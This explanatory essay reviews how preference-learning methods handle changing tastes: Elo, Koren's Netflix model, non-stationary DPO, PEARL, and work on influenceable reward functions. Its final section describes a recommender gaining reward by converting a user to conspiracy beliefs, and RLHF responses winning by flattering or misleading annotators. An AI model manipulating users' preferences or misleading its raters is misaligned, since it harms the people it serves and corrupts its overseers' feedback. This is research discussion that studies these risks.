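Chess federations have used Elo ratings for decades on players whose strength changes, although playing strength isn't a preference. Elo gives recent results more weight, which is a drawback for items that stay the same. In December 2023, Chatbot Arena replaced Elo with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to all its votes at once, partly because the language models it ranks are fixed.

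Elo and Glicko need repeated comparisons of the same items, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared. The nearest equivalent to an Elo or Glicko update is to keep training the reward model on new comparisons with a constant learning rate.

### Lasting and temporary taste

Koren tried discounting older ratings in the Netflix data. Predictions improved as he made the discount milder, and they were best with no discount. He argues that discounting removed more signal than noise, because much of a person's old taste persists and old ratings also help to show which films appeal to the same people.

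He kept all the ratings and put time into the model instead. The predicted rating of film $i$ by user $u$ on day $t$ is

$$\hat{r}_{ui}(t) = \mu + b_u(t) + b_i(t) + q_i \cdot p_u(t), \qquad p_u(t) = p_u + \alpha_u\,\text{dev}_u(t) + p_{u,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $b_u$ is how generously the user rates, $b_i$ is how well people in general rate the film, and $q_i$ is a list of the film's learned features. The user's taste $p_u(t)$ combines a lasting part, a part that drifts slowly as $t$ moves away from the average date of the user's ratings, and a part that applies to a single day.

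When one user compares two films on one day, $\mu$ and $b_u(t)$ cancel, so only the other terms affect the order. The single-day term can't help predict ratings on a future day, since there are no ratings from that day to fit it to. It is still useful in training because it accounts for odd ratings that would otherwise distort the estimate of lasting taste.

A version with 10 learned features per film was more accurate than a standard model with 200 features and no time terms. The model represents slow drift as movement in one direction, so it fits a gradual loss of interest in action films better than a taste for Christmas films that returns every December. Koren trained on individual ratings with a squared-error loss, so his result is only indirect evidence about pairwise scores.

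### Non-stationary DPO

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, which they revised in 2025, Son, Bankes and colleagues apply discounting to DPO. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

The exponent contains an extra −1 because $T$ is the period in which people will use the policy, one period after the last training period. The method assumes a dynamic Bradley–Terry model but doesn't estimate how the score changed over time. It fits only the present score and uses the weights to account for older data.

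They also bound how far the trained policy's average true score falls short of the best policy's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$d \, B^{1/2} \, n^{-1/4}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ is the total distance that the true weights move over all periods. The proof covers scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. It also requires comparisons in every period and a reference policy whose responses vary along every feature.

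If total drift $B$ is fixed, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with 4 times as many for standard methods when preferences are stable. But in this setting the number of comparisons $n$ grows in proportion to the number of periods. If preferences keep drifting at a constant rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The bound tightens only if $B$ grows more slowly than the square root of $n$.

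The bound also can't hold for every kind of drift that its assumptions allow. If all the drift came after the last training period, no comparison would reflect it. Adding more old comparisons then couldn't reduce the error, yet the bound would still shrink towards zero.

The theory suggests a discount of $1 - \sqrt{B/(dT)}$. In the paper's simulation, the true weights turn through a right angle in the middle third of 100 periods, and the formula gives about 0.94. Any discount from 0.5 to 0.97 kept accuracy above 80%. A 33-period window, as long as the stable stretch at the end, eventually did about as well as discounting. Longer windows did worse because they included old preferences. Outside a simulation nobody knows $B$, so a method that still works with a poorly chosen discount is useful.

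The tests with language models used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. For the main test, the researchers took 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and randomly assigned each to one of 100 periods. They simulated drift by switching reward models, using PairRM to label the pairs in the early periods and ArmoRM to label the later ones and the test set. They also varied the share of pairs on which the two reward models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.

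Discounting brought no advantage when the models disagreed on up to 70% of pairs. With more disagreement and a late switch, it beat plain DPO by up to 20 points, which is roughly what one would expect from the weights. If the switch comes after period 80, four-fifths of the labels are out of date, so plain DPO learns the old preferences. A discount of 0.95 gives the last 20 periods 65% of the weight. Keswani and colleagues' results suggest that real drift may be much smaller, at least over a few days.

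Two other tests used gradual drift. In one, the labels shifted from a helpfulness score to a safety score, and discounting beat plain DPO by more than 10 points. In the other, they shifted from American survey answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones, and discounting reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. The survey answers came from real people, but the researchers simulated the drift by blending two countries' answers, keeping only responses on which the countries differed by at least 20 percentage points.

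The survey test also included a version of DPO with the period number written into each prompt, but this version did no better than plain DPO. The test period, 101, never appeared in training, so the model had to extrapolate from the numbers it had seen.

In the sudden-switch version of the helpfulness and safety test, the researchers used the date of the switch to set the discount. Their formula gives comparisons from just before the switch about a hundredth of the weight of the newest ones. A developer wouldn't know that date, so discounting would probably do worse in practice. The test without drift is more reassuring, because discounting matched plain DPO there even though a discount of 0.95 over 100 periods leaves only as much information as about 39 equally weighted periods.

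### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounting applies to every pair, even those where preferences haven't changed. Suppose the company also compares items C and D, and 80% of people prefer C in all ten periods. A discount of 0.7 throws away nearly half the value of those comparisons too. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) try to make the forgetting selective.

Their system shows a user one of several responses and sees a rating for that response only. It therefore has to choose between the response with the highest score and one that it might learn more from. It picks the response with the highest value of

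$$\hat{r}(y) + k\, e_u \sqrt{g_y^\top M g_y}$$

Here $\hat{r}(y)$ is the predicted rating and $k$ is a constant. The running average $e_u$ tracks recent prediction errors for user $u$. The list $g_y$ contains the features the network computes for this user and response, and the matrix $M$ records how uncertain the model is for each combination of features. The second term, the exploration bonus, is large when predictions for this user have been poor and the response is an unfamiliar kind.

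Ordinarily, each rating shrinks $M$ along the features of the response shown, and nothing makes it grow again. If a user who liked short answers starts to prefer long ones, the model stays confident about length and rarely tries anything else. PEARL adds a step for errors larger than the user's running average:

$$M \leftarrow M + \eta\,(r - \hat{r})^2\, g_y g_y^\top$$

where $r$ is the actual rating and $\eta$ is a small constant. This restores uncertainty along the features involved in the error. If the user still likes formal answers, the model keeps most of its confidence about formality. The step doesn't change any scores itself. They change when the network retrains, which it does on the 2,000 most recent ratings, so a sliding window is still part of the method. Retraining also uses a squared error on single ratings. The pairwise loss appears only in the initial training.

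The main test uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 exchanges that each had four responses and a wide spread of ratings, and trained the model on half of each user's data. They then inverted the rating scale for some users, so that their favourite responses became their lowest-rated. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the exchanges.

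| Method | Nobody changes | 25% of users change | 50% change | 75% change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| No updates | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Updates, always the top score | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| Updates and exploration | – | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |

Updating the scores gives the largest gain, adding 6.0 points over a static score when half the users' preferences change. The static score does no better than random choice in that case. Exploration adds another 1.5 points, and selective forgetting adds another 2.5. Selective forgetting adds only 0.2 points when a quarter of the users' preferences change.

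Ten passes mean that the same user, prompt and four responses come up ten times. A single pass is closer to ordinary use, and the results there are much weaker. Always choosing the top-scoring response beat PEARL by 1.3 points when a quarter of users had changed. The two methods did not clearly differ when half had changed, and PEARL led by 4.7 points when three-quarters had.

PEARL also scored 6.0 points higher than a version with a uniform discount of 0.99 per interaction, and 2.7 points higher than one with 0.999. Those discounts applied to the uncertainty matrix, not the training loss, so the comparison provides little evidence about non-stationary DPO.

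Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy assume that preferences settle after a transition, and they exclude continuous drift, which they consider unrealistic. To test slower change, they invert the ratings of 75% of users in three equal steps over the first three passes, then hold the ratings fixed.

| Method | Pass 1 | Pass 3 | Pass 5 | Pass 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates, always the top score | 0.664 | 0.603 | 0.570 | 0.605 |
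| Updates and exploration | 0.627 | 0.589 | 0.583 | 0.639 |
| PEARL | 0.648 | 0.595 | 0.589 | 0.641 |

PEARL performs worse than the simpler method until preferences stop changing, and overtakes it only in pass 4. If preferences changed again every few passes, exploration might keep hurting PEARL's performance without producing the later gain. By pass 10, selective forgetting accounts for only 0.2 points of PEARL's lead.

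The change is also less gradual than it looks. A blend of two-thirds original and one-third inverted ratings still ranks the responses in the original order. The order then reverses for every affected user at once between the first and second passes.

The assumption that preferences generally settle is doubtful. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people's priorities shift throughout life, and that hunger or stress can change a choice within hours. Seasonal preferences, such as for a coat in winter and a shirt in summer, never settle either. The assumption is more plausible when preferences change because of a single event, such as a new job that changes which answers somebody finds useful.

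Neither PEARL nor non-stationary DPO has been tested on preferences that changed naturally. Koren's model has been tested on real changes in users' ratings, and Elo and Glicko have been tested on real changes in playing strength. Koren's is the only direct test of discounting older data when tastes really change, and it found that discounting made predictions worse.

### When the latest preference is the wrong target

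All these methods treat the current preference as the one to learn. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives an example where that is questionable. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. A score that discounts older preferences would rank the second request higher only because it is more recent.

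The problem is harder if the system can affect what people want. Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, by adding the user's cognitive state $\theta$. This covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the user's judgement. If the system takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, the next situation and the next cognitive state follow

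$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

and a user in state $\theta$ values the step at $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. The model doesn't settle which $\theta$ should judge each action.

In another example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gains from converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Collecting new comparisons and retraining may not help, because the converted Bob will say he wants more. In the ten-period example, the comparisons would look the same whether people came to prefer B on their own or because the company kept showing it to them.

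Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets and find a weakness in each.

| Target | Preferences that judge each action | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The user's at that moment | Pays the system to make users easier to please |
| Final | The user's at the end | Ignores earlier objections to being influenced |
| Initial | The user's at the start | Can block later changes of mind |
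| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the system | Gives up on helping users improve on that path |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at that moment, with influence forbidden | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic | The user's at that moment, one step ahead | Still rewards clickbait |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the user could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

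They place standard RLHF closest to the final target, and partly the myopic one, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore win by flattering or misleading the annotator. Son and colleagues describe their own method as a mixture of the privileged and initial targets. The method treats current preferences as correct, but future users will get a policy trained on their past preferences.

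A system that judges outcomes by people's initial preferences can still have an incentive to influence them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Shortening the system's planning horizon is a partial remedy. It would protect Bob, because the system benefits from converting him only after three steps. But it would encourage clickbait, which brings an immediate gain and a later loss of trust.

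ParetoUD is the researchers' own proposal. It accepts a policy $\pi$ only if every cognitive state the user could reach rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward according to $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. Among the policies that pass, it picks one such that no other passing policy does better for some states without doing worse for others. This permits a tutor whose pupils would approve of the lessons both before and after taking them. In Bob's case only inaction passes, since he wants opposite things in his two states.

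Another reply is that people don't change but learn what they wanted all along, so their later preferences are simply better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this approach and objects that it avoids cases where a fully informed person's values still change. In those cases, it says, somebody has to separate legitimate from illegitimate change. Kanwal and Tran want developers to do this by judging the path that preferences take, including whether people endorse it on reflection and whether it is free of manipulation. They point out that schools and addiction clinics already change people's preferences on purpose. Kanwal and Tran also distinguish immediate wants from longer-term commitments. On that view, Alice may have held both preferences all along, and the fast-food order is a poor reason to forget her first request.

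Comparisons alone can't supply these judgements. Carroll and colleagues show that changing the story in Bob's example, without changing any numbers, can make the influence seem desirable. The same problem arises for groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) notes that an AI system could shift a society's preferences by changing enough individual ones, or by affecting who belongs to it.

A developer can at least look for influence by giving some users an unpersonalised list. Their comparisons show roughly how preferences move without the system, and a gap between them and other users suggests that the system is causing part of the drift. This only approximates having no system, because the two groups may talk to each other and even an unpersonalised list affects people. Carroll and colleagues' evidence consists of small constructed examples in which they already know the user's preferences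 and how each action changes them. These examples prove that each target can fail, but don't show how often that happens with real users.
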